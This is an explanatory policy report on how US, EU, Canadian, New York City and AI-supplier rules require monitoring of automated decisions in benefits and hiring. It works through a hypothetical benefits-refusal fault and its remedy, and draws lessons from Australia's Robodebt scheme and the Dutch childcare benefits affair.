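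The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms, had identified no high-impact uses of AI. In September 2026 its inspector general reported that it had no process for identifying them and had not convened its AI governance board. The inspector general also found that the SBA's AI inventory omitted a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that managers told the inspector general the project was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the memorandum lists detecting fraudulent use of government services as a presumed high-impact purpose. The SBA accepted all six recommendations, including one to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

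An inspector general uncovered this case by looking beyond the inventory. Anyone relying on the inventory alone would have concluded that the SBA had nothing to monitor.

### The EU's division of work

The EU's AI Act gives providers and deployers of high-risk systems separate duties. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so the provider has to build in logging. The provider must also run a "post-market monitoring system". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, gives the definition as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems, in order to find out whether it must immediately take corrective or preventive action. Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for this monitoring and to collect data on the system's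 performance for as long as the system is in use.

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises deployers' duties, which include following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it in daily use, and telling the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. A bank that already has good controls on its credit models may therefore need to add little to meet this duty.

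This division of work has a weakness when a vendor provides the model and a benefits agency deploys it. The vendor has to judge how well the model performs, but the agency holds the payslips and appeal results. The agency must report risks and incidents, but it might not regard a slow rise in wrong refusals as either. A sensible contract would require the agency to send the vendor monthly error estimates and the vendor to announce every change to the model in advance.

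#### How long to keep the logs

Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 places a similar duty on providers for the logs they hold.

Six months is a short time to keep logs of benefits decisions. The agency would still have had the log for claim 048213 when it reversed its March refusal in May. But suppose it deleted each log after six months, then decided in December to look for everyone else whose one-off payments the model had counted as income. It would have logs for only about 50,000 of the year's 100,000 claims. Under the "suited to its purpose" wording, the agency has a good argument for keeping logs longer, at least until the deadlines for appeals and back payments have passed.

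#### What counts as a serious incident

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities under Article 73, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition in Osborne Clarke's text covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

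- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The agency's 1,000 wrong refusals don't clearly fit this list. A payroll error that costs someone ten weeks of income may not qualify, although it could if the person became seriously ill as a result. The higher rate of wrong refusals in Group B could qualify if the groups differ by ethnicity and the gap breaks discrimination law. The agency would have to measure the gap before anyone could report it. The Act now allows the agency to use sensitive data for this purpose but doesn't require it to.

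#### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that an amendment published that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for benefits, hiring and credit. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the extra burden on companies to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission wanted the date to depend on whether the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

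The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the classification rules, the logging requirement and the deployers' duties. It doesn't cover the articles on post-market monitoring and incident reports, which are in a later chapter. In practice, those articles probably won't apply to a benefits model until December 2027 either, because they concern high-risk systems and the rules that make such a model high-risk don't apply before then.

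Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. A vendor that lawfully put a model on the market before the deadline can keep supplying it without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly, in which case all of them apply. This saves vendors from rebuilding old products, but could make them reluctant to fix a serious fault if the repair involves redesigning the model. The 2024 Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, and Cuatrecasas lists no change to it.

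Until these duties start, an agency in the EU must still follow data protection, anti-discrimination and administrative law, all of which can give it reasons to check its decisions.

### Canada's directive

Canada's monitoring rule is in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. Departments have had to follow the directive for new systems since April 2020. The 2023 version requires them to document a system's decisions and monitor its outcomes "on a scheduled basis" to guard against unintended results and check that the system complies with the law. They must also publish information on how effective and efficient the system is.

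The directive covers more systems than M-25-21 does. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies whenever a system contributes to an administrative decision about a client, even if an officer makes the final choice. This is close to the test that Friedler prefers. The same tool can therefore fall under one set of rules and outside another:

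| AI use in a benefits office | US memorandum | Canadian directive |
|---|---|---|
| A score that an officer considers among other evidence | Covered only if it is a principal basis | Covered |
| A summary of a claimant's file for the officer who decides | Covered only if it is a principal basis | Covered |
| A pilot that affects real claimants | Can be exempt | Covered |
| A system of human-written rules that requires judgement | Not covered | Covered |
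| A rule that applies a clear legal limit, such as a minimum age | Not covered | Not covered |

The last row could still matter to the benefits agency. A program that refuses everyone with an income above €1,500 applies a clear legal limit, so both sets of rules would probably exclude it, even if a payroll error made it refuse people who were entitled to benefits.

The directive also has gaps. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, and it covers systems from before April 2020 only when a department changes them significantly. A person must make the final decision at the two highest of its four impact levels, but the monitoring duty is the same at every level and has no stated frequency. The immigration department's practice of redirecting "a certain percentage" of visa files to officers is compatible with this duty whether the figure is 1% or 20%.

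The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* lists better testing and monitoring, more transparency and stronger accountability for senior officials among the changes. The government's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the duties to document decisions and monitor outcomes. It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and every case in which a person overrides the system, and use these records to identify and correct problems. The government's summary of the final changes is too brief to show whether they include this proposal. The proposal would be useful because it connects complaints to monitoring.

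Departments that buy proprietary software must also keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it. The 2023 version of the rules requires them to keep a copy of every released version of the software, which would let an auditor rerun an old decision. Keeping copies is easy for a scoring model that runs on the department's own computers, but much harder for a language model that runs on the supplier's, because suppliers rarely hand over the model.

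### State and city rules on hiring

M-25-21 doesn't apply to private employers in the US, but some states and cities regulate the software those employers use for hiring. New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares selection rates, or the share of candidates who score above the median, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

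That is a form of statistical parity, so the audit can't show whether the tool rejected qualified people. The law also covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers for a 2024 study and found only 18 audit reports. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because they may not use a tool it covers, and outsiders can't tell which employers do. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city had found one problem among 32 companies where the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations.

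California employment regulations that took effect in October 2025 require employers to keep data from their automated decision systems for four years, eight times the EU's minimum for logs. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers and applicants about its use. The amendment doesn't require regular checks, but an employer that never reviews the results of its AI use will struggle to know whether it complies.

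### What AI suppliers require of their customers

An organisation that builds its system on a commercial language model must also follow the supplier's usage policy. Three large suppliers had rules on high-stakes decisions in the policies they issued between late 2024 and late 2025:

- OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Its list includes employment, housing, credit, insurance, migration and essential government services.
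- Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review outputs in areas such as healthcare, insurance, employment and housing before anyone relies on them, and requires customers to disclose the use of AI. These requirements apply to products that present outputs to consumers, so a tool that only caseworkers see may fall outside them.
- Google's December 2024 policy prohibits automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in high-risk areas, including social welfare, unless a human supervises them.

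Suppliers revise these policies often, so a customer should check the version that applies to its contract.

All three policies rely on human review, but none requires customers to measure whether it works. The caseworker who refused claim 048213 in 48 seconds without opening the payslips would arguably satisfy a rule that a person must review the decision. The policies also don't require customers to check a random sample of past decisions or report their error rates.

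#### What a supplier can observe

A supplier would struggle to check these things itself. If the benefits agency sent claim 048213 to a hosted language model, the supplier's computers would process the income figure, the instructions and the recommendation to refuse. The supplier wouldn't learn how long the caseworker spent on the claim, what the agency decided or that an appeal reversed the refusal in May. It would have no reason to doubt the income of €1,720, because the mistake was in the agency's payroll feed.

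Suppliers can scan prompts for signs of misuse, and they would easily spot 100,000 similar requests to assess benefit claims. But the requests would look the same whether a caseworker then spent twenty minutes reviewing each file or the agency's software sent out the refusals automatically. To tell the difference, the supplier would have to ask the agency for evidence, such as review times and the results of planted test cases.

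Many AI suppliers delete business customers' prompts after a few weeks, and some customers negotiate contracts under which the supplier keeps none. This protects claimants' privacy but prevents the supplier from investigating old decisions. When an agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer sees none of the prompts or outputs.

The supplier has information the agency needs, such as which faults other customers have reported. Usage policies mostly set conditions for the customer, so an agency that wants this information should ask for it in the contract.

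### How the rules compare

| Rules | Who monitors | What they must record | How often | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum | The agency | Documentation of the system and its use | "Periodic" human review, where feasible | The agency; OMB can ask for proof of compliance |
| EU, provider's duties (from December 2027) | The provider | Performance data and a monitoring plan | Throughout the system's life | The provider; authorities receive reports of serious incidents |
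| EU, deployer's duties (from December 2027) | The deployer | Automatic logs, for at least six months | While the system is in use | The deployer; the provider and authorities hear of risks and incidents |
| Canadian directive | The department | The system's decisions | "On a scheduled basis" | The department; the public sees information on effectiveness |
| New York City's hiring law | An independent auditor | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race or ethnicity | Every year | The public sees a summary |
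| AI suppliers' policies | The customer | No set record of decisions | Human review of each high-stakes decision | No routine reporting |

New York City has the most definite schedule and the most public results, but its audits measure only differences in selection or scoring rates. The EU's rules will produce the most evidence about how a system behaves, though most of it will stay with the provider and the deployer. An organisation could comply with any of the six sets of requirements without estimating how many people it wrongly turned away.

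A government could fill that gap at fairly low cost by requiring the benefits agency to have an outside body draw a random 1,000 refusals each year, review them blind and publish the share that were wrong. This would take about 500 hours a year and give an estimate within roughly 1.4 percentage points of the true error rate. Smaller organisations would need a lighter rule, such as pooling several years of reviews.

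## From a monitoring finding to a remedy for the people affected

When reviewers find a fault, the agency has to correct both the system and the decisions it has already affected. An engineer may be able to fix the system in an afternoon by changing how the payroll feed handles one-off payments, which stops new wrong refusals. Correcting past decisions can take months, because staff have to find each person, decide the claim again and repair the damage. This work is also easier to neglect, because the error rate on the agency's chart returns to normal once the system is fixed, even if the people wrongly refused haven't been paid.

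### Tracing one data error through the files

Suppose reviewers check a random 500 of the year's 20,000 refusals and find 25 wrong. Eight have the same cause as the refusal of claim 048213: the payroll feed counted a one-off payment as regular income. The sample suggests about 320 such refusals, with a 95% interval of roughly 160 to 630, but it identifies only eight people. To find the rest, staff search the stored inputs of every refusal:

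| Search step | Refusals left |
|---|---:|
| All refusals in the year | 20,000 |
| Income came from the payroll feed | 14,000 |
| The feed included a one-off payment | 1,100 |
| Income above €1,500 with that payment, but not without it | 420 |
| Wrong when a person decides the claim again | 300 |

Claim 048213 reaches the fourth step because the income recorded on it falls from €1,720 to €1,410 without the €310 payment. Only the last step has to be done by people, and it takes 210 hours at half an hour per claim. The other 120 claimants were ineligible for other reasons, such as wages from a second job that the feed didn't cover.

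Staff can also rerun the old model with the corrected incomes. If it still recommends refusing many of the 300, the agency has a second fault to find.

The search misses any one-off payment that an employer recorded as ordinary wages. To look for these, reviewers could check the payslips for a random 300 of the 12,900 payroll-based refusals with no recorded one-off payment. If they find no such case, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1%, or 129 people. Because some people could still be missed, the agency should also announce the fault and invite anyone who thinks it affected them to get in touch. It should check when the fault began, since earlier years may be affected too.

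### Deciding again, telling people and paying them

If these 300 people won appeals at the same rate as others whom the agency wrongly refused, about 120 of them have already won and about 180 are still without their money. The 120 should stay on the list, because a successful appeal may have given them the benefit without reimbursing the late fees they paid while waiting.

Someone who didn't handle the original claim should decide it again under the rules that applied at the time. Claimants shouldn't have to reapply, and the agency shouldn't turn them away for missing the appeal deadline, since they had no way of knowing about the fault. Before working through the files, staff should phone claimants to find out who is facing eviction and deal with those claims that day.

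The letter should explain the mistake, give the new decision and the amount, and name someone to call. Some people will have moved, so the agency also needs to try phone and email, and to check with other offices that may have a newer address.

If the benefit is €600 a month and the 180 people have waited seven months on average, the agency owes them €756,000 before interest. Each person would receive an average of €4,200 at once, and another office's software might count this one-off payment as income and cut their housing support. The agency should arrange for other offices to disregard the money, and should cover the debts and fees that the refusals caused. It should also tell every organisation that received the wrong income figure that it was wrong, which EU data protection law generally requires.

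Pausing debt collection gives people time but does not cancel their debts. The Dutch government paused collection for parents affected by the childcare benefits affair, described below. In February 2026, members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked about news reports that this well-meant pause had put parents back in debt.

### If the agency didn't keep the inputs or the model version

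The search above took little work because the agency had stored the income that the model used. With poorer records it would have to check far more claims:

| What the agency kept | Claims it has to check for this fault | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inputs and model version | 420 | 210 |
| Inputs only | 420 | 210 |
| Source of the income, but not the figure | 14,000 | 7,000 |
| Neither the source nor the figure | 20,000 | 10,000 |

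The missing version number makes no difference here because the fault was in the feed. If version 4.2 had misread correct incomes and version 4.1 had not, the agency would need to know which version handled each claim. Without that information, it would have to check every refusal from the months when either version might have been running. It also couldn't rerun the right model to confirm the cause.

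An agency that has lost the income figures might write to all 14,000 people and ask for their old payslips. If only half of the 180 who are owed money reply, 90 people remain unpaid, and they may well be the ones in the most difficulty. The agency could instead accept people's word, but it would then pay some who were never entitled. Since the agency lost the records, it seems fairer for it to bear that cost.

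### What an affected person can do

People who know that a model contributed to their refusal, and why they were refused, can seek a remedy without waiting for the agency to find them. Their rights to this information differ a lot between the US and the EU.

#### The US remedy clause

Under Vought's memorandum, people affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts", but only "when appropriate". An agency can extend an existing appeals process, and the process should not unnecessarily burden the individual.

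The clause lets the agency judge when a review is appropriate. None of the seven minimum practices requires an agency to tell people that it used AI, although the Biden administration's memorandum required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. The clause also helps only people who ask, so if one of the 180 claimants appealed and won, it would not require the agency to look for the other 179.

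Claimants keep their rights under other laws. The US Constitution, for example, generally entitles people to notice and a hearing before the government stops a welfare benefit they already receive.

#### Solely automated decisions in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the decision.

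In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended this rule in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to a commentary published by Mondaq, the rule doesn't apply if someone at the bank makes the decision, but that person must actually think it through, and their involvement must not be "merely apparent".

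The claimant in claim 048213 could therefore argue that the refusal was effectively automated, because it was made after 48 seconds and nobody had opened the payslips. The best evidence for this is in the agency's own log.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a March 2026 draft compromise among member states appeared to drop this change.

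#### The right to an explanation

A second ruling set out what an explanation must contain. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. It said that handing over an algorithm is not enough, and that it could be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result.

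If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

The clearer refusal letter suggested earlier for claim 048213 already mentions the €310 payment. The agency would only need to add that the income would have been within the limit without that payment.

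The AI Act's *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even if the decision wasn't solely automated. This right covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

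It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. Its start date was 2 August 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives as the date the Act becomes generally applicable. The July 2026 amendment, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, doesn't postpone Article 86. But as with the articles on post-market monitoring, an agency could argue that the right has no effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply in December 2027.

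The duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that a high-risk system is involved has been postponed, and Digital Policy Alert tracks its new fixed dates. So even if Article 86 already applies, people may have a right to an explanation more than a year before they have a right under the Act to be told that a high-risk system is involved.

#### Getting one's own decision record

The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. For claim 048213, this should include the income and its source, the score, the stated reason and the decision. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that people can learn when and why staff looked at their data, but usually not which employee did. The claimant could therefore probably find out when the caseworker opened the file. The right doesn't cover the model or other people's files, so the claimant couldn't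 use it to discover that 299 others had the same problem.

Organisations can refuse excessive requests, but the limits are in dispute. In March 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on a case, described by Mondaq, in which a German optician refused a man's request for his data, made 13 days after he signed up for its newsletter. A proposed amendment would let organisations charge for or refuse a request if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The law firm Arthur Cox contrasts this lower burden of proof with the court's decision, and reports that the EU's data protection authorities want lawmakers to reconsider it. Under the proposed wording, an agency might say that a benefits claimant who wants their file in order to win an appeal has a purpose other than data protection.

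### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's mostly automated Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. Software flagged people whose annual income in tax records didn't match what they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. If they didn't explain the difference, or no longer had their payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for the next six would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no work.

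The software followed rules that people had written and learned nothing from data. M-25-21 would therefore probably not count it as AI.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that using averages in this way was inconsistent with social security law, according to a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. In 2017 a tribunal member overturned debts for the same reason. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions of this kind, so other people with similar debts couldn't rely on them. The government conceded only in November 2019, in a test case, that a debt based on averages was unlawful.

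The agency could identify the victims fairly easily because it knew how it had calculated each debt. By the time a judge approved the first settlement in June 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. According to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*, most refunds went out in late 2020, and payments similar to interest followed in September 2022. Those later payments totalled about A$112 million.

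That settlement predated the evidence the Royal Commission uncovered. The victims' lawyers appealed in September 2024. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. Attorney-General Rowland's announcement, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, described this as the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Refunds and compensation total about A$1.3 billion.

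Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), people had to register by 6 March 2026 or lose the right to claim. The agency sent notices by post, email, text message or online inbox, but only about 125,000 people registered, according to the broadcaster SBS. That is fewer than a third of the 433,000 people, although some of the others may not have been eligible. A scheme that pays people from the agency's own records doesn't exclude those who fail to register.

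The government also had to stop the compensation from harming the people who receive it. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* sets out changes so that the money won't count as income for people on benefits, and other government schemes can't claim it back. Payments should start before the end of 2026, over a decade after Robodebt began, but the income tax exemption may not become law until mid-2027.

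### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back their entire childcare benefit, often over small mistakes. From 2013, a self-learning risk model chose some of the claims to check, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But people, rather than the model, did most of the damage. Officials made the decisions, and fraud teams picked out many families by investigating whole childcare agencies, so even a perfect audit of the model would have missed much of the harm.

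In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers ignored the memo. That August the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the parents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of redress for the parents.

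#### Finding the parents

Parents had to come forward themselves, and officials had assessed all applications, more than 69,000, by the end of 2025, according to a February 2026 letter to the Dutch parliament. *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ergin and Palmen, 2025), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, explains that parents who passed a quick first check received €30,000, followed by a full assessment of their case.

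The results are in *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the government's answers to parliament in March:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---:|
| Parents recognised as victims by the end of 2025 | 43,753 |
| Victims whom the first check missed and the full assessment recognised | 14,805 |
| Average payment after the full assessment | about €40,400 |
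| Total cost by the end of 2025 | about €6.9 billion |
| Total budget | €11.6 billion |
| Court orders to decide a case by a set date | 17,937 |
| Orders the agency failed to meet in time | 14,083 |

The first check missed about a third of the recognised victims. It got money to the others quickly, but stopping there would have left out nearly 15,000 people. By the end of 2025, spending came to about €158,000 for each recognised parent. This is far more than the average payment, partly because the spending also covers debts, support for families and a staff that peaked at over 2,300.

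Parents also waited a long time for their own files, which could run to more than a thousand pages. Redacting and supplying a file took 91 days on average in 2025, and 45 days in early 2026.

#### What the missing records did

Some parents qualified partly because the agency couldn't prove that it had written to them before cancelling their benefit. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation and that senior officials had ignored internal warnings, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

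Palmen rejected this in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament. The dispatch records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. Settling the question would mean repeating every full assessment, including the interview with the parent. Palmen refuses to do this because it would be impractical and would cause families more uncertainty, so nobody will find out how many payments were mistaken. Promising parents that they can keep the money still seems right, since many of them had already lost years fighting the same government.

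#### Damage that is still unrepaired

About 26,000 parents are likely to claim for further losses. One route for these claims would have taken another 10 to 20 years, so the government is moving people to faster ones. It aims to finish financial compensation by the end of 2027. *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (Hart van Nederland, September 2026) reported that a foundation handling many of these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675.

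Compensation also can't repair all the harm. Some parents lost custody of their children, and EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised re-examination of all those files would not go ahead for now. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to a victim's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. Compensation can also reduce the local benefits of parents living abroad, because the Dutch exemptions don't bind other countries.

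### Does monitoring make anyone accountable?

People in both governments recognised the problem years before anyone acted. This casts doubt on the view that monitoring produces accountability, because both governments already had a finding. Critics also make several more specific objections, and the evidence for the usual replies varies.

An agency that checks its own decisions can pick an easy sample or a lenient definition of "wrong". Having an outsider draw the sample removes much of that freedom. For example, the US government cited the inspector general's random sample of Medicare Advantage denials, described earlier, when it tightened the rules on denials in 2023. This is decent evidence that outside sampling can change policy, but not that patients now get fewer wrong denials.

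**The results stay internal.** Robodebt's unpublished tribunal decisions are an example of the harm this does. Publication can put pressure on companies. *Actionable Auditing* (Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, 2019) retested three companies' face-analysis software about six months after a public audit had named them. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the audit hadn't covered had error rates of 23% and 31% for this group. The three audited companies might have improved anyway. They also had customers to lose, which a benefits agency doesn't, so publication alone will probably affect an agency less.

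An average can hide errors that affect particular people. The benefits agency could truthfully report that 97.4% of its decisions were right while 180 people waited for money because of one fault. Giving outsiders access to the data helps, because they can look for patterns that the agency never searched for. After outside investigations found bias in the Dutch student-grant checks described earlier, the government announced in November 2024 that it would repay more than 10,000 students, at a cost of about €61 million. This is the clearest case here of a finding about a group leading to payments to individuals.

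The EU is extending this kind of access only to public bodies, not to claimants or researchers. Under the amended AI Act, national authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market regulator, which can request it from the provider or deployer.

**A review can be used to defend a system that should not exist.** In April 2017, Australia's ombudsman criticised how Robodebt treated people but did not rule on whether it was lawful, and the government later cited the report to defend the scheme. More accurate averages would not have helped, because the method of calculating debts from averaged income had no basis in law.

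Binding stop rules are the usual reply, but they have the least evidence behind them. In 2020 a court in The Hague ended the use of SyRI, a Dutch programme for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to privacy. That judgment came after years of use and didn't rely on a stop rule set in advance. M-25-21 does contain such a rule, but each agency judges its own compliance.

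Penalties may not get an agency to follow a rule either. The Dutch repair agency had to pay when it missed a court's deadline, yet it missed almost four in five of these deadlines. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that the payments no longer worked as an incentive, as the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledges. The agency couldn't work fast enough. A stop rule should be easier to follow, because switching off a recommendation takes far less work than deciding thousands of cases.

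The rule would also need triggers other than the error rate. For example, a tribunal's ruling that a method is unlawful could automatically suspend the method unless the agency appeals within a month. Under that rule, the Australian government would have had to either defend Robodebt in a higher court or stop using averages in 2017, more than two years before it stopped.
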